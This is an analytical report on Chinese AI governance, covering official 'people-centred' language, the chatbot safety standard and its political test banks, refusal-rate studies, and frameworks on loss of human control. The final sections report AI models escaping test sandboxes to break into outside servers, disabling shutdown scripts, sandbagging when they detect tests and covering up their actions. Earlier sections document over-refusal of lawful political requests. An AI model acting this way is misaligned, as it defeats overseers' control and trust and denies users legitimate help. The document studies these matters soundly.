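| "AI Plus" Opinions, August 2025 | State Council | yi renmin wei zhongxin |

The two texts that the central leadership addressed to its own officials use Xi's phrase, while those by experts and diplomats use Hu's. With so few texts, the pattern may be partly chance, and diplomats do sometimes use Xi's phrase. At the UN, they promote the Global Development Initiative, Xi's 2021 plan for aid and development, with a "people-centred" principle that is yi renmin wei zhongxin in Chinese.

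Which phrase a text uses is also a poor guide to the rights it protects. The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), issued by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, use the more collective phrase but also protect research participants' right to know what is happening and to choose. For violations, the Chinese text allows authorities to stop the project, take back its funding and bar those responsible from public research money. The expert committee's Ethical Norms use the wider phrase but carry no penalties.

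In the "AI Plus" policy, a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, Xi's phrase mainly concerns who benefits. The State Council wants most sectors to adopt AI quickly and promises, in the Chinese text, that "all the people" will share the results. An individual could not use this promise to object to a particular system.

### How the G20 gave the phrase an international source

Trade and digital economy ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. They were following the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to Agence Europe's *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people*. They titled one section of their joint statement "Human-centered Artificial Intelligence" and attached AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

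The G20 ministers gave "human-centered" a fairly specific meaning. In their principles, they asked developers and users of AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", including freedom, dignity, privacy and internationally recognised labour rights (G20, 2019). They wanted safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", meaning a person can still make the decision. They also said people harmed by a system's output should be able to challenge it, using information they can understand. The principles were not binding, but China and the other members supported them.

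Two years later, CAICT and JD Explore Academy summarised the G20 principles as a call to be yi ren wei ben and to develop trustworthy AI. They described the principles as universally recognised and trustworthy AI as a "global consensus". The translation was natural, since yi ren wei ben was already the familiar Chinese phrase for putting human beings first. But it was also a Party slogan, and a Chinese author who used it could now cite Hu Jintao and the G20 at once. The summary also left out the list of rights, so someone who read only the white paper would not learn that the ministers had tied "human-centered" to democratic values.

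Chinese experts did not adopt the G20's wording at once. The Governance Principles, which the expert committee issued eight days after the Tsukuba meeting, contain neither Chinese phrase.

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, repeats the first of the committee's 2019 principles, on well-being and societal security, almost word for word under the heading yi ren wei ben. So although the phrase could by then be attributed to the G20, the content came from China's own principles. The Chinese text puts yi ren wei ben in quotation marks, probably to mark a slogan rather than a borrowed term, since the drafters also put them around "AI for good".

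### What the 2023 Initiative promises

A "people-centered approach" is the first of 11 proposals in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The proposal covers humanity's well-being and its rights and interests, the security of society, and help with problems such as climate change, but it includes no procedure for complaints.

The clearest equal rights in the Initiative belong to countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, to be free to build and use AI on the same terms. The government opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which plainly covers American limits on chip exports. It also wants developing countries to have more say in the rules and get help closing the gap with richer ones.

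Individuals appear in other proposals, under which governments should protect personal privacy and developers should avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The fifth proposal makes research and development organisations responsible for keeping AI "always" under human control. "Human" here means people as opposed to machines, so the requirement would be met if a ministry, a company or an army kept control, whatever the people affected thought of the decisions.

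China has used the Initiative at the UN ever since. The UN General Assembly (2023) circulated it as an official document on 30 October 2023. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that in September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that global agreement on AI should rest on people-centered development, fairness between countries, and peaceful and controllable AI. Two months later China (2025) resubmitted the Initiative's text as its contribution to a UN commission on science and development.

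The wording is not completely fixed, however. In the Chinese version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the principles open with xiangshan weimin (向善为民), roughly "for good and for the people", followed by respect for sovereignty and then an orientation towards development. China's UN representative sent the plan to the Secretary-General in a letter of 30 July 2025.

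The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular forum for these arguments, first met in Geneva in July 2026. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report published that month by Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) argued for putting access first. Yao argues that without cooperation, poorer countries may remain data providers, customers and followers of other people's rules, so governments have to ask how to make AI affordable and useful in more countries as well as how to prevent risks.

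This is a serious argument. A right to challenge a diagnosis made by AI does little for a patient whose hospital cannot afford the system, and poor countries have good reason to care about languages and computing power that rich countries take for granted. But the argument also suits Chinese suppliers. Yao's examples include a Malaysian company that runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek models. The company can keep and modify an openly released model, but it still depends on a foreign supplier for chips. Chinese bank regulators counted that kind of dependence as a risk in 2014. Yao does say that cooperation should not create new dependency, and recommends helping countries build their own computing, data and testing capacity.

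### The European "human-centric"

European officials usually write "human-centric". The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is to promote human-centric and trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The adjective is as vague as yi ren wei ben, and no one could win a case with it, but the law around it makes it stronger in practice. Under the AI Act, a person can complain to a supervisory authority and demand an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can also sue a company and claim compensation.

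China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is a fairer comparison with these laws than a diplomatic text. It gives individuals the right to know how an organisation uses their data and to withdraw consent. If a company's solely automated decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse the decision, and can go to court if the company ignores the request. On paper, then, a rejected loan applicant has fairly similar rights in Shanghai and Paris.

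The two systems differ more when the government uses the data. The Chinese law applies to state bodies, but they don't need consent to use data for their legal duties, and they don't have to tell the person if doing so would interfere with those duties. If they break the rules, the law requires a higher-level or responsible government department to order them to correct the problem. Citizens can sue an agency in some cases, but the courts work under the Party's leadership. European courts are independent of the government and have struck down surveillance laws. European protection also has a gap, since the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

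### A 13-year-old with an AI companion

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, relatives or romantic partners. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued binding rules for them, which took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, compares the final rules with a December 2025 draft.

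Suppose a 13-year-old girl in Chengdu wants to use such an app. The provider needs a parent's consent because she is under 14. It must offer a mode suited to her age group and must not show her content that could produce extreme emotions or lead her to copy unsafe behaviour. It may not offer her a virtual boyfriend or mother. At 16 she would no longer need a parent's consent under this provision, but the ban on virtual partners and relatives would still apply.

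If a user talks about suicide, the provider must step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft rules also required "manual take-over", meaning a human would take control of the conversation. Concordia AI thinks the regulators dropped requirements like this because companies would have struggled to meet them at scale. The agencies also limited the rules to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", so a tutoring program is exempt even though a lonely child could become attached to one.

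This is strong protection against companies, and in one respect it is stronger than the EU's AI Act. The Act bans systems that exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it has no specific ban on virtual partners for minors. A French regulator would therefore have to show exploitation and likely harm, while a Chinese regulator only has to show that the company offered a virtual partner to a minor.

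The Chinese rules protect users mostly through duties that the provider owes and officials enforce. The girl decides very little, which is normal in child protection but makes the rules a poor example of individual freedom. To notice talk of suicide, the provider also has to monitor what she writes. None of the provisions Concordia AI describes limits what the police may do with those conversations, and the CAC, which oversees the app, also controls political content online. If officers asked the company for her messages as part of their legal duties, the family would have to rely on the privacy law, and might never learn of the request.

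### Does the Chinese phrase leave the state unconstrained?

Critics of the phrase think the collective meaning is the main one. *People-centred*, an entry by China specialists in the Decoding China dictionary of Chinese political terms, argues that the official usage blurs the individual (ren), the people (renmin) and the nation (minzu), and so puts society's goals above personal liberties and pushes aside the rights of individuals and ethnic minorities. The 2023 Initiative gives this reading some support, since it makes the security of society a condition of people-centered AI, and the equal rights it sets out most explicitly are those of states.

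Decoding China is less convincing about the Chinese wording. It gives only Hu's phrase, yi ren wei ben, as the original of "people-centred", but one of its examples, the Global Development Initiative, uses Xi's phrase. Yang, a Party official, argued in 2008 that ren was broader than renmin because it included human rights. The entry's criticism of Hu's phrase therefore partly belongs to Xi's, and some of the blurring it describes comes from using the same English translation for both.

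Defenders can point to rights in Chinese texts. Under the Ethical Norms, people have a right to refuse an AI service or stop using it, and suppliers should inform users and get their consent. The privacy law makes several similar rights enforceable. Chinese state media have defended the phrase on other grounds. The Global Times, a Party newspaper quoted in Decoding China, complained in April 2024 that "certain countries" had smeared China's people-centred approach to technology. It said China wanted every country to benefit from new technology, without one country dominating. This argument concerns fairness between countries and doesn't address complaints about how a government treats its own citizens.

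The rights to know, refuse and withdraw are also mostly useful against companies. A person can delete an app but cannot withdraw from a police camera network. The Ethical Norms forbid officials from misusing their authority over AI, but they are only guidance. The criticism is therefore stronger as a claim about Chinese law than about the meaning of yi ren wei ben.

Some Chinese legal scholars want to change that law. On 9 April 2026, the day before the companion rules came out, a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft "AI Basic Law". According to AI Safety in China, the draft would give rights to people affected by AI in six articles and restrict the state's use of AI in four more. It would also ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance", though this would still allow any surveillance that another law permits. The lead author, Chen Kun, has also proposed a separate law on AI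 in the public sector. The legislature has not adopted the draft, and two articles in state media that month argued that China was not ready for a single AI law, or that passing one would be unwise, because the technology was changing too fast.

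## How does social stability enter the meaning of safe AI?

Before a company in China can offer a chatbot to the public, it normally has to assess whether the product is anquan (safe or secure) and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company checks whether the chatbot insults women, leaks trade secrets or undermines "social stability", among many other things. Social stability enters the meaning of safe AI through this routine process, in which regulators define anquan with a list of forbidden content and companies write test questions based on that list.

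### Which services need an assessment?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023. The CAC's much stricter April draft had required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars proposed changes at roundtables and in articles, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text only requires developers to take effective measures to improve these qualities in their training data.

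A concern with social stability helps determine which AI systems regulators examine at all. If a company trains a general-purpose chatbot that only its own staff use, the Measures don't apply. Once the company offers it to the public, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that discusses the news with thousands of people probably has both. These rules don't cover a far more capable system that designs chemicals inside a private laboratory, because it has neither.

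### What "core socialist values" covers

Article 4 requires the company to uphold core socialist values, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect other people's rights, and make its service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

The Party adopted 12 core socialist values in 2012. They include patriotism, harmony and friendliness, as well as democracy, freedom and the rule of law as the Party understands them. The Measures use the phrase "core socialist values" mostly as a heading for illegal content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, so a chatbot doesn't have to show that it is friendly or patriotic to pass review.

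The Measures don't explain how to carry out an assessment. TC260 explained this in a technical document published in February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which turned the five duties into 31 risks in five groups. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China kept the list when they turned the document into the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the public security ministry helped draft the standard.

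| Group | Number of risks | Share of the 31 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 26% | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 16% | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Individual rights | 7 | 23% | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Reliability | 2 | 6% | Serious errors, answers that don't help the user |

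Only three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly about protecting the state: incitement to subvert state power; harm to national security, interests or image; and incitement of separatism or "undermining national unity and social stability". Three others are terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and pornography, which companies in many countries try to keep out of their chatbots. The remaining two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, could cover either a fake cancer cure or a rumour about a leader.

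Political items make up a small part of the list, but they are among the vaguest. An accurate account of a mining disaster could harm the national image, and a question about unpaid wages could touch on social stability. The standard doesn't define either term and leaves the company to write its own procedures for recognising each risk.

Companies can get some guidance from sample questions. China Media Project examined a set that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped write and that was sold as a supplement to it. The questions test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity. They also treat some academic research and public art as possible terrorism or extremism. These judgments don't follow from the word anquan or the wording of the 31 risks, because the political meaning becomes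 specific only when someone writes the questions.

### How a risk becomes a test

The Hangzhou company starts with its training data. It has to sample each source before and after collecting from it, filter everything it keeps, and then check a sample of the result. For this it needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. Filtering can remove political subjects as well as insults. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard on training data, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

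The company must then test the chatbot itself, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language the service supports. It must update the bank at least once a month. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
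| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The tests give political content more weight than the list of risks does. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, core socialist values and discrimination, and 20 for each of the others. The keyword library must include at least 200 terms for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for the other three groups. The questions that a chatbot should refuse only have to cover the first two groups, so a company could pass the refusal test without showing that its chatbot refuses to defame someone or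 reveal a trade secret.

However, political answers have no separate pass mark. If the company writes only the minimum 50 questions for each risk under core socialist values, those questions make up 400 of the bank's 2,000, or a fifth. A chatbot that got a third of them wrong and everything else right would score about 93 percent on a representative sample and pass. It would probably fail the refusal test, though, since many of the same questions belong there.

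The last row of the table prevents the company from simply making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions China. The questions that the chatbot should answer must include at least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, its history, its national image and its "heroic martyrs", and the answers must still be free of the 31 risks. Because the company has to produce acceptable answers on many political subjects, it has a reason to steer the chatbot towards the official account as well as to block questions.

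### From the report to the market

Under TC260's 2024 document, the company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Each provision gets one of three results: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If a company misses a requirement but describes what it has done so far and how it plans to comply, the overall conclusion is that it partially meets the requirements. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report, which gives these senior managers a personal reason for caution. One person can fill two of these roles.

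The company submits the report when it files the service through the local CAC office. Regulators also test models themselves. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite Carnegie Endowment research reporting that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing on whether the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. This is better evidence of the regulators' priorities than the order of the 31 risks, because it concerns how they used the list.

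By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the total had been 748 at the end of 2025. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices because they run on a model that someone else had already filed. Foreign brands go through the same process. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to news that Apple's AI service had completed its filing for tablets and laptops that November.

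After launch, the Hangzhou company must display the model's name and filing number. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the incident. It must also monitor its users. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take measures such as suspending anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company can set these limits itself.

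Besides these routine duties, the CAC runs campaigns. During one from April to July 2025, it reported that the security company 360 and another firm had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" (quoted in Pan and Xu). The first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a July digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals don't show how much of the material was political and how much was fraud or pornography.

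### What happens when people ask?

In July 2025 China Media Project put a few questions to three Chinese models: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. One question, in English, asked for exchange programmes that help preserve the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. The sample questions for the standard treat such efforts as a threat to national unity. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and produced statements praising the government's protection of minority cultures. Qwen3 listed some programmes but added praise for official work. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model answered that there had been none.

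The answers fit the sample questions closely, but a handful of questions can't show how often this happens. China Media Project also reached DeepSeek's model through a third-party provider, so the answers may differ from those a user of the company's own app in China would get.

In a much larger test, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model. They based the questions on human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

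Even when the Chinese models answered instead of refusing, their replies were usually shorter, and DeepSeek's were completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A user who has never heard of Liu might believe this, whereas a refusal would at least show them that information is missing.

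Pan and Xu looked for explanations other than censorship. Chinese training data does not seem to be the whole cause, because the Chinese models would then behave much more like the American ones in English. They refused less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 Measures took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

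The study has limits that Pan and Xu acknowledge. It can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and three of its four Chinese models date from 2023. The questions also came largely from material that the government was known to censor, so the refusal rates don't apply to political questions in general. And a refusal doesn't always mean censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which studied questions about political figures, counted some replies as refusals because the model said it didn't know the person.

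### Criticism or mobilisation?

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and comes closer to showing what the restrictions protect. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four American ones and two smaller open models.

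When asked in English, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

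Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it only expressed an opinion or helped organise people. The table shows the Chinese models' refusal rates in all three settings.

| | Expresses an opinion | Organises people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

The models were more likely to refuse requests that opposed the government, but requests to organise people increased refusals more. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. If the restrictions only enforced loyalty, these requests should have been among the least likely to be refused. A concern with stability fits the pattern better, since a government that fears crowds may also worry about supportive ones. The pattern also matches Article 17, which applies to services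 with a "capacity for social mobilization", whichever side they might mobilise.

The models still refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. But when researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95 percent of such criticism as non-mobilising. Developers may block more than they need to because a political mistake could have worse consequences for them than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this explanation directly, and general safety training or the training data might also be responsible.

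American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies. It found that American models sometimes behaved as though the speech restrictions of countries such as China and Saudi Arabia applied to users elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). So a refusal to discuss Chinese politics doesn't by itself show that a model has passed through the CAC's process.

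Refusal rates can also miss other forms of control. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models evaded 23 percent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. They did so by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified replies. This pattern would be expected if companies had to limit refusals and still avoid forbidden content, but the experiment doesn't show that the standard caused it. In a US government test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

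It is less clear where in a service the restrictions are. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help to spread political claims, Kimi's developer blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China with a filter outside the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on sensitive Chinese subjects, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance from them. The location of the restrictions probably varies by model. A foreign company can avoid a filter by running the model on its own computers, but it would have to retrain the model to remove what the developer trained into it.

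### Is political security the core meaning?

China Media Project argues that the standard protects users but puts political security first. In Chinese policy, political security (zhengzhi anquan, 政治安全) means above all the security of the Party's rule and the socialist system. On this view, a Chinese company that promises "AI safety" abroad is using the name of a system that treats some peaceful political speech as dangerous. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge had contributed to the standards.

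There is some support for this argument in the text of the standard, and more in how regulators apply it. The standard lists political risks first and gives them extra weight through its keyword and refusal tests. The Measures apply the assessment to services that could influence or mobilise the public, and the CAC's auditors have concentrated on political answers. A company that wants to stay in business therefore has good reason to treat political risks as the most urgent.

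But China Media Project goes too far when it contrasts the standard's questions with ordinary tests for suicide or radicalisation. The standard's 31 risks include harm to a person's physical or mental health and the promotion of terrorism and extremism. A company that never tested for these would not be following the standard. The other groups of risks also include real harms to people, such as a chatbot inventing a criminal record for someone.

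Another reply is that regulators can use the same system for other dangers, despite its political purpose. Singer and Sheehan note that earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes gave CAC officials practical experience with AI companies. Officials learned which information was useful and what they could realistically ask companies to change. The algorithm registry from those years became the basis for filing generative AI. Under the 2023 Measures, companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and the standard requires them to retest a model after important updates. Regulators could add help with biological weapons to the list of risks and test for it with the same question banks, samples and reports.

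TC260 had already moved in this direction in its 2024 document, where it told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test questions or pass marks to these risks and did not include them among the 31 risks.

The existing methods would work better for some of these dangers than for others. A tester can find out whether a chatbot explains how to make a poison by asking it and reading the answer. But the pass mark would have to be much stricter, since the present one allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for weapons. A tester who wants to find out whether a system would copy itself to another computer has to give it tools and a task and watch what it does, because reading its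 answers to 2,000 questions would not be enough. The Measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, although a system could copy itself before the public had access to it.

The requirements in the 2025 national standard no longer include the warning about deception, self-copying and weapons. By then TC260 had covered such dangers in a separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

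## When did "controllable" come to cover loss of human control?

Over about two years, "controllable" also came to mean that AI must not escape human control, though no Chinese official announced the change. In September 2024 TC260 listed such an escape as one risk among many, and a year later it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In July 2026 Xi called in a speech for AI to be anquan kekong, the phrase regulators had once applied to bank servers, and to always remain under human control. The expert committee had asked for human control in 2021 but had not described how people might lose it.

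### One risk among many

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 called only for "oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation used by the newsletter AI Safety in China.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), or Framework 1.0, on 9 September 2024. Under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order, it lists the risk of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In this scenario, AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. In the Reuters translation, TC260 wrote that such a future could not be ruled out, but the official English edition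 has the firmer "there is a risk".

TC260 paired each group of risks with countermeasures but offered very little against loss of human control. For ethical risks, it told developers to filter training data to prevent discrimination. It also called for efficient emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and public safety. An emergency control in a power station can shut down the station's own AI, but not a copy running on a rented server elsewhere.

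None of the four principles in Framework 1.0 mentions loss of control, but the document uses the term elsewhere in its everyday sense, for systems such as self-driving cars that go wrong through misuse or attack. TC260 also kept the older concern about suppliers, warning that certain countries could use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools.

### "Unprecedented" risks

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase that appeared to be new in Chinese government statements on AI, according to AI Safety in China. As in 2018, he said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, but this time he called for systems to achieve this by monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and handling emergencies.

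That machinery could be used against a chatbot that leaks data, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a system that nobody can stop. The published account of the session doesn't mention AGI or generative AI. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public. Xi also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, as he had in 2018. The session is therefore good evidence that the leadership took AI risks more seriously, but it gives little indication of which risks they had in mind.

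The same difficulty arises with an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, ten days before the session. Chen wrote that stronger risk assessment was needed to keep new technologies "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". AI Safety in China suggests that Chen's use of the slogan shows concern about losing control of AI. It might, but by then officials had been repeating the slogan for more than six years, and Chen also wrote about advanced countries that try to block latecomers.

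### What Framework 2.0 changed

TC260's next version, Framework 2.0, is much less ambiguous. It came out on 15 September 2025 and added a principle that Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Chinese heading in the 2026 edition is kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong (可信应用、防范失控). It puts kexin, the engineers' word for "trusted", next to shikong, "loss of control", so part of trusting an AI system is now trusting it to stay under human control.

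| | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Scenario | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control | AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power |
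| Role of humans | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors | Humans keep the final decision at critical stages |
| Means of stopping a system | Not specified | "Circuit breakers and one-click control" |
| Annex on trustworthy AI | None | Added, with human control at the top |

The leap in the second row makes the scenario harder to deal with, because a model that improves a great deal between two tests may be running under safeguards that engineers built for a weaker one. If a model improves slowly, testers can find a new ability and adjust the safeguards before the next one appears.

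The annex, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", requires a human control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority" (quoted in Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). TC260 proposes the circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally trips by itself when something crosses a limit, while a one-click control depends on a person noticing the problem. TC260 was partly applying an existing measure to a new danger, since CAICT had asked for a one-button shutdown in 2021.

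The annex also asks for value alignment, meaning that a system's aims should match human ones. Alignment is supposed to make a system behave well without supervision, with control as the backup if it fails. The term also has a political side in China. TC260 writes in its 2026 edition that false or biased training data can impair a model's value alignment and lead it to produce illegal information. For a Chinese company, illegal information includes the political content that the generative AI standard prohibits.

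Chinese experts presented the new principle as a large step. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote in an explainer that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported. Wang was writing on the CAC's own website, so a favorable view was to be expected. Wang also wrote that the framework guards a bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

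Sheehan and Singer are more careful, counting nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and pointing out that control of political content, not loss of control, has driven China's binding rules so far. They also note that for the Party, an AI that escapes human control has escaped the Party's control as well. This may partly explain why loss of human control fitted so easily into the existing vocabulary. Officials who had spent years trying to keep information "controllable" could worry about a machine that ignores instructions without abandoning that aim.

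The official announcement similarly varied the leadership's formula. In the translation given in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an official from the national computer emergency centre hoped for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, whereas Xi had used "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". Geopolitechs describes the first framework as a declaration and the second as an instruction manual, which is fair, though the second framework is not a law.

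### Xi's speech of July 2026

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi made four proposals. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety/security and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控). According to The Straits Times, he told the authorities to pay close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, and said AI should "always remain under human control". The experts use "intrinsic" for risks that come from the technology itself and "derivative" for risks that spread from it into society. TC260 had used the same terms to sort its lists.

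Xi had used almost the same words about human control in his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but by July 2026 there was a vivid example to go with them. Zhong Yan (2026) describes it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?"), published on Qiushi's website. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. The researchers had lowered the models' safety restrictions but barred them from direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

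Zhong rightly concludes from this that a capable system can do harm without malice, because it can reach a bad result through hundreds or thousands of small operations. What it finally does may be unsafe even if everything said to it is safe. Zhong doesn't mention China's tests, but the point applies to them, since the standard for chatbots mostly judges one answer at a time.

Zhong also argues that the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and cites the break-in as proof. One incident can't prove that, and there was a counterexample a month later. In August, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox (a sealed environment for running software that might misbehave) at Britain's AI Security Institute.

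### From a possible future to reported cases

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), quotes Xi's second proposal word for word as the guiding principle. Xi had thus adopted an idea that experts wrote down in 2024, and they now received it as an instruction.

In 2024 TC260 wrote about the future. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" describes things that, according to industry reports, models have already done:

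- Some refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on with the task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test results.

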